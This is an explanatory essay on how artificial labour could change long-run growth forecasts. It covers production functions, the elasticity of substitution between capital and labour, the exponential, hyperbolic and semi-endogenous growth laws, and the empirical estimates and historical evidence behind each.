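# Labour, capital and growth forecasts under advanced AI

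## What it means for a factor to accumulate and to limit growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the amount an economy produces. Economists trace it to two inputs, or factors of production, and to technology, which determines how much a given quantity of inputs yields. The inputs are labour (the work people do) and capital (machines, buildings, software and other things people have made to use in production). Output per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) contrasts this record with the possibility that AI will break that trend.

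Many long-run forecasts extend a rate of that kind. They rest on the assumption, often unstated, that an economy can turn part of its output into more machines but not into more workers. AI systems and robots that do human work would weaken or remove this asymmetry. Anyone making or judging a forecast would then need to know how much of the past growth record depended on it.

### Output, and who receives it

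A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. With K for the stock of capital, L for labour and Y for output, it reads:

Y = F(K, L)

Growth economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, justify this by imagining a second earth with the same labour and capital as the first, which would presumably produce as much. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the 1956 article behind the standard growth model, noted that constant returns in capital and labour rule out any scarce resource, such as land, whose supply is fixed. A forecast in which machines multiply a thousandfold depends on the absence of such a resource far more than Solow's model did.

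The income from production goes to workers and to the owners of capital. In a competitive market each factor earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings, because a firm that paid less would lose the worker or the machine to a rival. The labour share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output, and the capital share is calculated the same way for capital. Under constant returns the two add up to one. In developed economies the capital share has stayed near a third for a long time. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) presents the International Labour Organization's labour-share series for 2004 to 2025. The series counts employees' pay, benefits and employers' social contributions. It also counts the part of self-employed people's income that rewards their work, but not the part that is a return on capital,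 such as a shopkeeper's return on the shop.

If capital earns its marginal product, the capital share is also the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. With a capital share of one third, 1% more capital raises output by a third of a percent, and 1% more labour raises it by two thirds of a percent. So for small changes, the shares show how much each factor limits output.

For larger changes one needs the formula itself. The commonest is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each factor's exponent equals its share:

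Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling capital while keeping labour fixed raises output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. Doubling labour alone would raise it by 59%. Doubling output through capital alone would require eight times as much capital. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains that at some point every worker is fully occupied running the machines that already exist.

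### Two questions that are easy to run together

Capital grows by a simple rule. Each year the economy saves some fraction s of its output and invests it, while a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, owns capital worth 300, saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. It invests 20 and spends 15 of that on replacements, so its capital grows by 5. As capital accumulates, replacement spending grows in proportion to it, but output, by the Cobb-Douglas formula, grows only a third as fast. When capital reaches four times output, all the saving goes on replacements and accumulation stops. With the same workers and technology, output levels off about 15% above where it started. A higher saving rate would raise that level, but output would still stop growing once it got there.

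An accumulable factor is one whose stock an economy can raise by investing output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the term in this sense in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Capital is accumulable, but labour currently is not. On Davidson's account, labour was accumulable until the late nineteenth century because more output fed more people, and this link broke only when richer families began to have fewer children. Whether labour is accumulable therefore depends on the period and could change again.

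The binding factor is the input whose scarcity limits output at a given moment, so that more of the others adds little. In Solow's simplest case, "the first bottleneck to be reached limits the rate of output". Suppose that every lorry needs one driver. A firm with ten lorries and eight drivers delivers eight loads, and an eleventh lorry would add no deliveries. If the firm had ten drivers and eight lorries instead, lorries would be the binding factor.

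A factor can limit output whether or not it can be accumulated. Capital, for example, is the limiting factor in a country that has lost its machinery in a war. Accumulation matters because it determines whether a shortage lasts. A firm short of lorries can save up and buy more, but saving won't help it find drivers if the whole economy is short of them. Capital shortages therefore tend to end on their own, provided that saving keeps ahead of the growth of the workforce, and over decades the factor that cannot be accumulated becomes the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the later and more technical version of their survey, describe today's economy as one in which capital grows along with output, labour does not, and the scarcer factor holds output back.

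Long-run growth in income per person has therefore had to come from technology that makes each hour of work go further, rather than from adding more machines. Trammell and Korinek put this improvement in technology at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Economists who lack a direct measure of technology use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

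### How readily one factor replaces another

Lorries and drivers are an extreme case. Most firms can partly make up for a shortage of workers by buying better equipment, and the more they can do so, the less the shortage limits output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one factor with another. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, σ is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers. At σ = 0 they do not change the ratio at all, just as people buy left and right shoes in equal numbers whatever each costs. At an infinite σ they buy only whichever factor is cheaper.

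When the elasticity of substitution between two factors is below 1, they are gross complements. If one becomes more plentiful, its price falls so far that its share of income shrinks. Food and other goods are also complements, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. When the elasticity is above 1, the factors are gross substitutes, and the one that becomes more plentiful takes a larger share of income.

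The formula that builds σ in as a constant is the CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution). Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought it into economics in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A and B represent technology that increases the effective amounts of capital and labour. Capital's share of income is (AK/Y)^ρ. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the production function becomes Cobb-Douglas, in which factor shares are constant.

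Every economy in the table starts with a capital share of one third, and its capital then multiplies while its workers and technology stay fixed.

| σ | Output after capital doubles | Output after capital rises 100-fold | Capital share after the 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.5 times | 0.5% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.26 times | 4.6 times | 33% |
| 2 | 1.30 times | 16 times | 83% |
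| Infinite | 1.33 times | 34 times | 98% |

The second column is nearly flat, so an economist watching an ordinary decade, in which capital per worker changes by some tens of percent, would struggle to tell these economies apart by their output. The values in the third column differ more than twentyfold from top to bottom. Long-run forecasts concern the third column, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the second, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast given without its σ.

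When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, output never exceeds 1.5 times its starting level, however much capital accumulates. At σ = 1 output has no ceiling, but growth from capital alone slows towards zero. Above 1, capital can keep output growing by itself if the economy saves enough. In 1956 Solow included an example with σ = 2, one of several he worked through, in which income per head rises without limit and without technical progress. Most estimates put today's σ at or below 1, which is why labour limits growth.

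The same arithmetic applies to any input. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, gives the example of software, on which the United States spends about 2% of its output. If AI made software free and unlimited while everything else stayed as it was, and σ between software and everything else were 0.5, total output would rise by only about 2%, because the other inputs would limit it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to individual tasks and treats each one as essential. Even if the output of every task but one were unlimited, the remaining task would still limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call such limiting tasks weak links, and in their projections these are mostly the tasks that people still do.

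### Labour that an economy can build

So far the division has been tidy. Machines accumulate, workers do the things machines cannot, and firms can swap one for the other only so far. Edhan and Hellman's word for what disturbs it is artificial labour: AI systems and robots that do human work but that firms can build, own and multiply like capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a model of how automation pays for itself, give artificial labour a letter of its own, Λ. With b for the share of tasks that machines do, output is

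Y = K^α × M^(1−α), with M = [(1 − b) × h × L^ρ + b × Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is capital's share, M is a blend of human and artificial work, and h is the boost that AI gives to people in the tasks they keep. Edhan and Hellman set ρ between 0 and 1, which makes human and artificial labour gross substitutes inside the blend, while ordinary equipment goes on complementing the blend as a whole. An office needs desks and servers whether a person or a program handles the claims. So in production Λ sits where L sits. Its growth, though, follows the rule for capital, investment minus wear:

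dΛ/dt = (investment in artificial labour) − δ_Λ × Λ

Other writers have reached for much the same idea under other names. *AI and the Economy* (2026) has "synthetic labor", and *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) argues that "digital labor" is a third factor, partly like a productive asset and partly like a worker. Not everyone bothers with a third factor. Erdil and Besiroglu keep two and let L cover human and digital workers alike, so that L itself rises with investment:

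dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ_L × L

where f is the fraction of investment that goes to AI and c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. Trammell and Korinek mostly keep two factors as well, but count the new machines as capital and let σ rise.

These are largely bookkeeping choices, but they can mislead a careless reader. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the factor called labour includes digital workers and earns a constant 70% of income however many of them there are. As their number grows, a growing part of that 70% goes to their owners. The International Labour Organization's measure counts only what people earn by working, so by that measure the labour share would be falling. Below, income from artificial labour counts as part of the capital share.

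The economy that stalled after growing 15% did so because saving could buy more capital but not more labour. If saving can buy both, then doubling both doubles output, which doubles saving, and the cost of replacing worn-out machines never catches up with saving, provided machines are cheap enough for investment to exceed wear in the first place. This also weakens the usual way of forecasting growth to 2100, because population figures are no guide to the size of a workforce that firms can order from a factory. Davidson found that the published projections typically take labour from outside the model, often from United Nations population figures.

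Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world. Since 1900, gross world product has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson points out that at 30% it would double every two or three years. Over ten years, it would grow almost fourteenfold at 30%, compared with an increase of about a third at 3%.

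Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, such as 50% growth from 60 to 90 after a catastrophe has cut output from 100 to 60. Both definitions of explosive growth concern how fast output grows. Hyperbolic growth is a pattern in which the growth rate rises with output, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An economy growing at a steady 35% a year is explosive but not hyperbolic, and a hyperbolic economy can spend centuries growing at less than 1% a year. Trammell and Korinek's 2020 guide uses "growth explosion" to mean hyperbolic growth, so "explosion" can refer to either.

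Artificial labour makes 30% growth conceivable, which is far from making it likely. As long as people remain essential to enough of the work, human labour still limits growth and extra machines add little, as in the top row of the table. If machines take over enough of the work, capital (including artificial labour) becomes the scarce factor, and saving then adds to what is scarce. We don't yet know whether capital will replace labour as the limiting factor or, if it does, which of the growth laws that economists fitted while labour was the limit will still hold.

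## The growth laws in use and the conditions each one assumes

Long-run forecasts mostly extend one of three growth laws. Under constant exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year. Under hyperbolic growth, that percentage rises as the economy gets bigger, a pattern that appears in estimates going back thousands of years. Under semi-endogenous growth, the long-run rate depends on population growth, so if the population stops growing, the economy eventually barely grows. Each law fits some stretch of the past reasonably well, but their forecasts for 2100 differ enormously, mostly because each law allows different factors to accumulate.

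### Constant exponential growth

Solow's model assumes that labour grows at a constant rate n and technology at a constant rate x, both set outside the model. Saving adds capital until capital grows as fast as output. From then on, output grows at n + x and output per person at x. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and technology by 2%, the economy grows by about 3%, however much people save. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, compares technology in this model to an anchor too light to hold a ship in place but heavy enough to cap its speed. The model can describe steady growth, but because it assumes constant n and x without explaining them, it gives no reason to expect steady growth to last.

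Economists liked the model partly because it reproduces some regularities that Nicholas Kaldor set out in 1961, which became known as Kaldor's facts. Output per worker and capital per worker rise at steady rates. The ratio of capital to output and the rate of return on capital hardly change, and workers and owners of capital keep roughly the same shares of income.

In the same year Hirofumi Uzawa proved that growth of this kind requires technical progress to work as though it multiplied the number of workers. In the CES function, B has to rise while A, the technology that multiplies capital, stays constant. (Cobb-Douglas is the exception, because a rise in A there can't be distinguished from a rise in B.) Capital already grows as fast as output because people invest a steady fraction of output, so under constant returns effective labour has to grow at the same rate. If output grows by 3%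 and the workforce by 1%, B has to grow by 2%.

Any growth in A on top of that would change how income is split between capital and labour. If σ = 0.5 and A rises by 2% a year while the ratio of capital to output stays constant, capital's share, (AK/Y)^ρ, falls from a third to a sixth in 35 years. Capital's share has not fallen like that in the rich countries, so either technology has mostly multiplied labour or σ has been close to 1.

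Extending the steady 2% therefore also assumes that future inventions will make people more productive but will not let machines operate without them. Artificial labour would remove that need for people. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on what the Industrial Revolution implies for AI, accordingly argues that Kaldor's facts are incompatible with rapid substitution away from labour, because the labour share could not stay at its current level.

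### Hyperbolic growth

The steady growth rate does not extend back more than 150 years. In the estimates that Kremer (1993) assembled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, world population took about 1,200 years to double from its level in AD 1, but under 40 years to double after 1950.

Kremer's explanation starts from land. With Z for land, N for population and θ for land's exponent, output is

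Y = A × Z^θ × N^(1−θ)

The supply of land is fixed, so a larger population has less land and lower income per head. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above a subsistence level and shrinks whenever it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income per head. If θ is a third, a 1% improvement in A supports 3% more people.

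The technology, in turn, comes from the people. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and any number of others can use an idea once it exists, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast. With q for research output per person:

growth rate of A = q × N

Put the two parts together and population grows at the rate qN/θ, in proportion to its own size.

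Kremer tested this against 37 periods from a million years BC to 1990. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The population grew by 0.06% a year when it was 170 million in AD 1, 0.6% when it was 900 million in 1800 and 2% when it was 3 billion in 1960. The slope would have been zero if the rate of new ideas had been unrelated to the number of people. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people at the start, had advanced faster.

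A little calculus gives the date at which a law of this kind reaches infinity. Write

dY/dt = k × Y^c

so that the growth rate is g = k × Y^(c−1). At c = 1 the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If c is above 1, rearrange to get Y^(−c) dY = k dt and add up the left side from today's output to infinity. The sum is finite, so the time on the right is finite too:

years until output is infinite = 1 / (g × (c − 1))

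With growth of 3% today and c = 1.5, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.03 × 0.5), or about 67 years. Growth reaches 6% after 33 years, when output is four times today's. It reaches 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, after 60 years, when output is a hundred times today's and about seven years remain. The date depends heavily on c. It is 333 years away at c = 1.1 and 33 years away at c = 2.

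Nobody takes the infinity literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, whom Kremer describes as electrical engineers, fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, presumably in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The projection failed early. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman instead fitted the law to world output from 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to 2019 ($73.6 trillion), with both figures in 1990 dollars. His model includes random shocks, so output can deviate from the curve. The fitted exponent is about 1.55. In projections from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

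Roodman's model partly fails a test against historical data. He fitted it only to data before a given date and then compared the next data point with simulated paths. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so the nineteenth century grew faster than the model predicted. Every point since 1990 was low relative to the simulations. Leaving the shocks aside, the formula above requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 for output to reach infinity in 28 years with an exponent of 1.55, but output had actually been growing at a little under 4%. A forecaster who uses the 2047 date is therefore assuming that growth will rise back to the model's path.

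### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

The hyperbolic law assumes that every important input responds to output. In Roodman's toy example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input goes from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

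Davidson describes the same loop in history: more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Labour stopped accumulating in the leading economies around 1880, when families became smaller in what is known as the demographic transition. More output still led to more machines and research, but no longer to more people.

Kremer had derived from the model itself that population growth would eventually stop accelerating. Technology improves faster as population grows, but people can multiply only so fast. Technology eventually outpaces population, income per head rises above subsistence, and at high incomes parents choose smaller families.

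A weaker feedback loop through capital and technology remained. On Davidson's account, the returns to those two alone were too small to keep growth accelerating, and growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. The account is neat because a single change explains both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth after it. It also makes the law conditional, because the reason growth stopped accelerating would no longer apply if artificial labour let higher output expand the workforce again.

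### Semi-endogenous growth

Cutting one link explains why growth stopped speeding up, but it doesn't explain why growth held at a steady rate. The growth models of the early 1990s had trouble here. In many of them the growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers, and rich countries had been adding researchers for decades without growing any faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected those models on this evidence and proposed a repair, which economists now call semi-endogenous growth. With R for the number of researchers:

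growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the gain from more researchers working at one time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If a fixed fraction of people do research, R grows at the rate of population growth, n, and so

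long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. A larger population raises the level of technology and income, but they keep growing only if the population does.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives evidence that β is above zero. Between the early 1970s and 2010s, the density of computer chips grew steadily at about 35% a year, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Across the US economy, productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s while research effort has multiplied. The aggregate figures are roughly consistent with β = 3 if λ = 1, which makes r about a third. Population growth of 1% a year then supports productivity growth of only about a third of a percent a year.

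US income per person has grown by around 2% a year, but Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population. He attributes the rest to rising education, a better match of people to jobs and a growing share of people in research around the world. None of these can continue forever, because lifespan limits years of schooling and the share of workers in research cannot exceed 100%. On this reading, the steady 2% reflects a long transition rather than a permanent growth rate.

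If the number of researchers stopped rising while productivity was growing at 1% a year, the equation with β = 3 implies that growth would fall to 0.5% after 33 years and to a third of a percent after 67. Technology would keep improving, but ever more slowly. Davidson calls such stagnation this century highly plausible, alongside explosive growth. The equation does not require R to consist of people, so research by AI could change the outcome.

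### When land was the limit

Labour hasn't always been the scarce factor. The best-documented change in the factor limiting growth is England's escape from dependence on land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson measured it in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), using records from 1250 to 1870.

*When Did Growth Begin?* estimates productivity growth from wages and population because reliable output figures were not available. In an economy with fixed land, more workers means lower wages, and the curve relating the two is steeper the more land matters to production. If wages rise without a fall in population, the curve has moved, and that movement is productivity growth. To estimate the steepness, the paper uses the Black Death of 1348, whose causes were unrelated to the economy. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, each 10% fall in population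 went with a rise in wages of about 7%. The estimate leaves out the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague.

England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, with no visible gain in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to about 1600, at 2% a decade.

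From 1760, the estimates also draw on records of land rents and the capital stock. Population and capital were both growing, so rents should have risen sharply if land had mattered as much as before, but they rose only modestly. The estimated exponent on land fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860, while labour's rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and capital's from 0.23 to 0.35.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall in land's importance mainly to steam. Before steam, energy came from food, fodder and wood, all of which need land. In England and Wales, coal supplied about a tenth of energy in 1560 and over nine tenths in 1850, when total energy use was 28 times higher. The researchers' method measures the fall in land's importance better than it identifies the cause. Imported food and cotton may also have held English rents down.

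Forecasts that ignore a change in the exponents can misjudge productivity growth. With the exponents held at their old values, productivity appears to grow by 16% a decade in the early nineteenth century, but when they are allowed to move, the figure is 5%. Most of the apparent surge in invention was the economy becoming less dependent on land, a fixed factor. That shift also affects how much productivity growth raises wages. In one variant of the model, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages fourfold at the old importance of land and 19-fold at the importance it had by 1860.

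A forecaster in England in 1750 with an excellent model of the previous 500 years would have expected population growth to lower wages, and would have been badly wrong over the next century. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws a parallel with labour today but gives reasons for caution. The labour share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, and labour has far more varied uses than farmland. The change in England also took a century and came nowhere near growth of 30% a year.

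### Can anyone trust the ancient numbers?

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the population history that most of this literature uses, acknowledged half-jokingly that some of their numbers were guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off jump from one kind of economy to another fits the evidence at least as well.

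In the exchange under the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a smooth acceleration with random shocks needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth eras, and that it fits the centuries after 1500, where the data are best. Christiano also calculated that if the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace from 10,000 BC would have expanded it 13,000-fold by AD 1. No one believes that, so growth must have been slower earlier. But if the AD 1 estimate is too low and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is plausible, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 disappears. The result therefore depends on a Roman-era population estimate that could easily be off by half.

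Roodman made a different point, that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to size, while any exponent above 1 still leads to infinity in finite time, only later. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't settle much because Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 can't rule out an exponent of exactly 1, which is plain exponential growth.

The English study estimates zero growth before 1600 and growth after, but it can't settle whether there was a jump. Its model is designed to detect breaks between periods of constant average growth, and the rate that Kremer's data imply for 1200 to 1500, 0.4% a decade, is well within its margin of error. The study does weaken one of Kremer's assumptions. It finds that population recovered from a plague with a half-life of more than a century, whereas Kremer's simple model assumes that it adjusts immediately.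 That delay matters little over several thousand years, but a great deal over the few centuries with good data.

The semi-endogenous law raises a more damaging problem. If ideas get harder to find, Kremer's population growth rate is proportional to N^(λ − βθ), where θ is land's exponent, rather than to N. Kremer assumed that postwar productivity growth of 2% a year was the long-run result of 1% population growth, which gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. With θ at a third, the power is then 1, as the hyperbolic law requires. But in Jones's accounting, population explains only a fifth of postwar growth. With Jones's λ = 1 and β = 3, the power is zero and growth would have been exponential throughout, or would have slowed down if the higher English figure for land is used. Garfinkel also reports that recent estimates of a key parameter may remove the hyperbola. The mechanism behind Davidson's story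 could still be right in outline, since β may have been lower when fewer discoveries had been made, but nobody has measured β for periods as early as the Bronze Age.

The simplest argument comes from history. Davidson notes that growth in world output passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold rise would bring 30%. These ratios depend on ancient rates that might have been 0.01% or zero, and with zero in the denominator any future rate looks possible. The record firmly supports only that growth once rose by about three percentage points. But an economist in 1600 who refused to consider growth beyond anything yet seen would have ruled out the modern economy. Davidson concludes from the raw data only that a forecaster shouldn't rule out a further acceleration, and the data support that conclusion. They don't show when an acceleration would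 happen, so a forecast has to get the date from the conditions in the table, particularly whether labour can accumulate again.

| Law | Factors that accumulate | Binding factor | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | Capital. Labour and technology grow at fixed rates from outside the model | Labour | Machines that work without people, so that the labour share drifts; or a lasting change in the growth of labour or technology |
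| Hyperbolic | Capital, technology and labour | Land, which new ideas keep making more productive | An essential input that stops responding to output, as labour did after about 1880; or ideas that get harder to find too quickly |
| Semi-endogenous | Capital and technology | Labour, above all the number of researchers | Artificial labour that does research or production, so that the effective workforce grows with investment |

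## How easily machines replace workers: the estimates

Labour limits output in two of the three growth laws, and how tightly it does so depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The CES formula gives these results for an economy that starts with a capital share of one third and increases its capital tenfold while its workers and technology stay the same.

| σ | Output (start = 1) | Capital share | Highest output that more capital could ever bring |
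|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.2% | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.73 | 16% | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.02 | 28% | 38 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | No limit |
| 1.25 | 2.44 | 44% | No limit |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.0 | 83% | No limit |

For any σ below 1, the ceiling in the last column is 1.5^(σ/(1 − σ)), where 1.5 is one divided by labour's starting share. Investors would stop adding machines long before reaching it, because the return on each machine falls. After the tenfold rise, each machine earns 2% of what it earned at the start if σ is 0.5, 22% if σ is 1 and 54% if σ is 2. It earns as much as before only if machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

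The ceiling climbs steeply between 0.5 and 1, which is unfortunate, because many of the careful estimates fall there.

### Why official statistics cannot fix σ

A simple estimate of σ is the growth of capital per worker divided by the growth of wages relative to machine costs, and governments publish figures for both. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, calculates these growth rates for the American private sector from 1987 to 2021. Capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year and relative wages by 0.9%, which gives a σ of about 1.9.

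That division goes wrong if technology was changing the mix as well. In the CES function, with W for the wage and R for the rental cost of capital,

growth of K/L = σ × growth of W/R + (1 − σ) × growth of B/A

where B is the technology that multiplies labour and A the technology that multiplies capital. If the two grew equally fast, σ is 1.9. If B grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than A, the same figures give a σ of 0.5. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and prices cannot separate such cases. An economist who wants σ therefore has to assume something about technology, or find wages or machine prices that moved for reasons unrelated to it. Much of the disagreement among the estimates starts here.

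### What the published estimates add up to

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, gathered 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 published studies. Counting each study equally, the average is 0.9, which they think is badly inflated. An average that close to 1 might lead a forecaster to use Cobb-Douglas, which assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

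Their main reason is publication bias. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who gets one changes the method or leaves the result out. Noise produces estimates that are far too high just as often, but a σ of 2 does not look impossible, so researchers report them. Without this bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true value, but in this literature the least precise ones are also the largest. Gechert and colleagues fitted a line relating the estimates to their standard errors and found that the value at zero error was about 0.5. Four methods that do not assume a straight line gave values between 0.43 and 0.55. By one of these methods, positive estimates were six times as likely to be published as negative ones.

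Gechert and colleagues then lowered their estimate from 0.5 to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, by giving more weight to the methods they trust. They prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and methods that use the rental price of capital to those that use only wages. The second preference matters a lot, since estimates based on wages average 1.1 and those based on the rental price average 0.5. They concede that these preferences are subjective, so their earlier estimate of 0.5 is more reliable.

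Young's own estimate, from 61 American industries, is also around one half. It depends on the assumption that yearly shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and bought-in materials are unrelated to one another, and Young acknowledges that the exact figure requires "restrictive articles of faith". A survey of estimates for the United States alone, by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, put the plausible range at 0.45 to 0.87. Over that range, the ceiling in the table rises from 1.4 to 15 times today's output, so long-run forecasts remain very uncertain even if economists agree that σ is below 1.

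The best-known estimate above 1 is Karabarbounis and Neiman's (2013) figure of 1.25, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. They documented a fall in workers' share of income since the early 1980s in the large majority of countries and industries. They argued that information technology had made investment goods cheaper, that firms had responded by shifting from workers to machines, and that this accounted for about half of the fall. This explanation requires σ to be above 1, because below 1 cheaper capital raises labour's share. They estimated σ by comparing how capital prices moved in different countries.

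Glover and Short (2020), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, repeated the cross-country comparison with a measure of capital's rental price derived from growth theory. If σ were above 1, labour's share should have fallen most where that price fell most. Most of their samples showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, and they concluded that σ is near or below 1. They attributed part of the earlier, higher estimate to an omitted variable. Differences in efficiency between countries that are correlated with wages can also push any cross-country estimate upwards. There is little evidence for a σ of 1.25, though it remains possible.

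### From one factory to the whole economy

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used the other way around the 1978 proof, which is to find wage differences that technology did not cause. They compared plants in high-wage and low-wage areas, using the American census of manufactures. Since a high local wage might itself reflect better technology, they also used wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which attracts workers. They estimated that σ within a plant is between 0.3 and 0.5.

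An economy can replace workers even when its plants barely do. If wages rise, plants that rely on machines can undercut plants that rely on people, and customers move to them. Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy of producers who cannot substitute at all may behave like Cobb-Douglas in total. Oberfield and Raval measured how much this adds:

σ of an industry = (1 − χ) × σ within plants + χ × ε

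The index χ is 0 when every plant uses the same mix of machines and workers, and 1 when some plants use only machines and the rest only workers. ε measures how strongly production moves between plants when their costs change. For 1987, an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of 0.43 within plants, an ε of 2.9 and a χ of about 0.1 give an elasticity of 0.68, which matches the reported industry average. Including shifts between industries raises the figure to 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole. Across years, the estimates range from 0.5 to 0.7.

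Estimates of σ also depend on how long plants have had to adjust. When Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over the years, σ was 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 after the plants had adjusted. A forecaster who uses a factory estimate in a thirty-year projection will therefore set σ too low, unless they allow for slow adjustment and for customers changing suppliers. Comparisons between plants also cannot show how inventors would respond if labour became expensive everywhere, because plants in Ohio and Texas, for example, choose from the same machines at the same time.

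These estimates also bear on Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation. Labour's share of income in American manufacturing fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011. With σ below 1, the rise in wages relative to machine costs should have raised that share, by about a tenth of a percentage point a year on Oberfield and Raval's figures. Other factors lowered it by 20 points between 1970 and 2010. Oberfield and Raval call this residual "bias of technical change", which includes automation, offshoring, changes in markups and anything else that shifts demand away from workers.

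### What automation does to the measurement

If σ is as low as 0.5, Young's American figures for 1987 to 2021 imply, oddly, that the technology that multiplies capital got worse by about 0.9% a year. For neither kind of technology to have declined, σ would have to exceed 1.38. Jones and Tonetti find a similar fall, of 1.0% a year, from 1950 to 2023.

Machines probably took on more of the work rather than getting worse. A given stock of machines then covers more tasks and looks less productive in each, while workers concentrate on fewer tasks and look more productive. So a σ below 1 fits the record well only if automation, or something that looks like it, was going on throughout.

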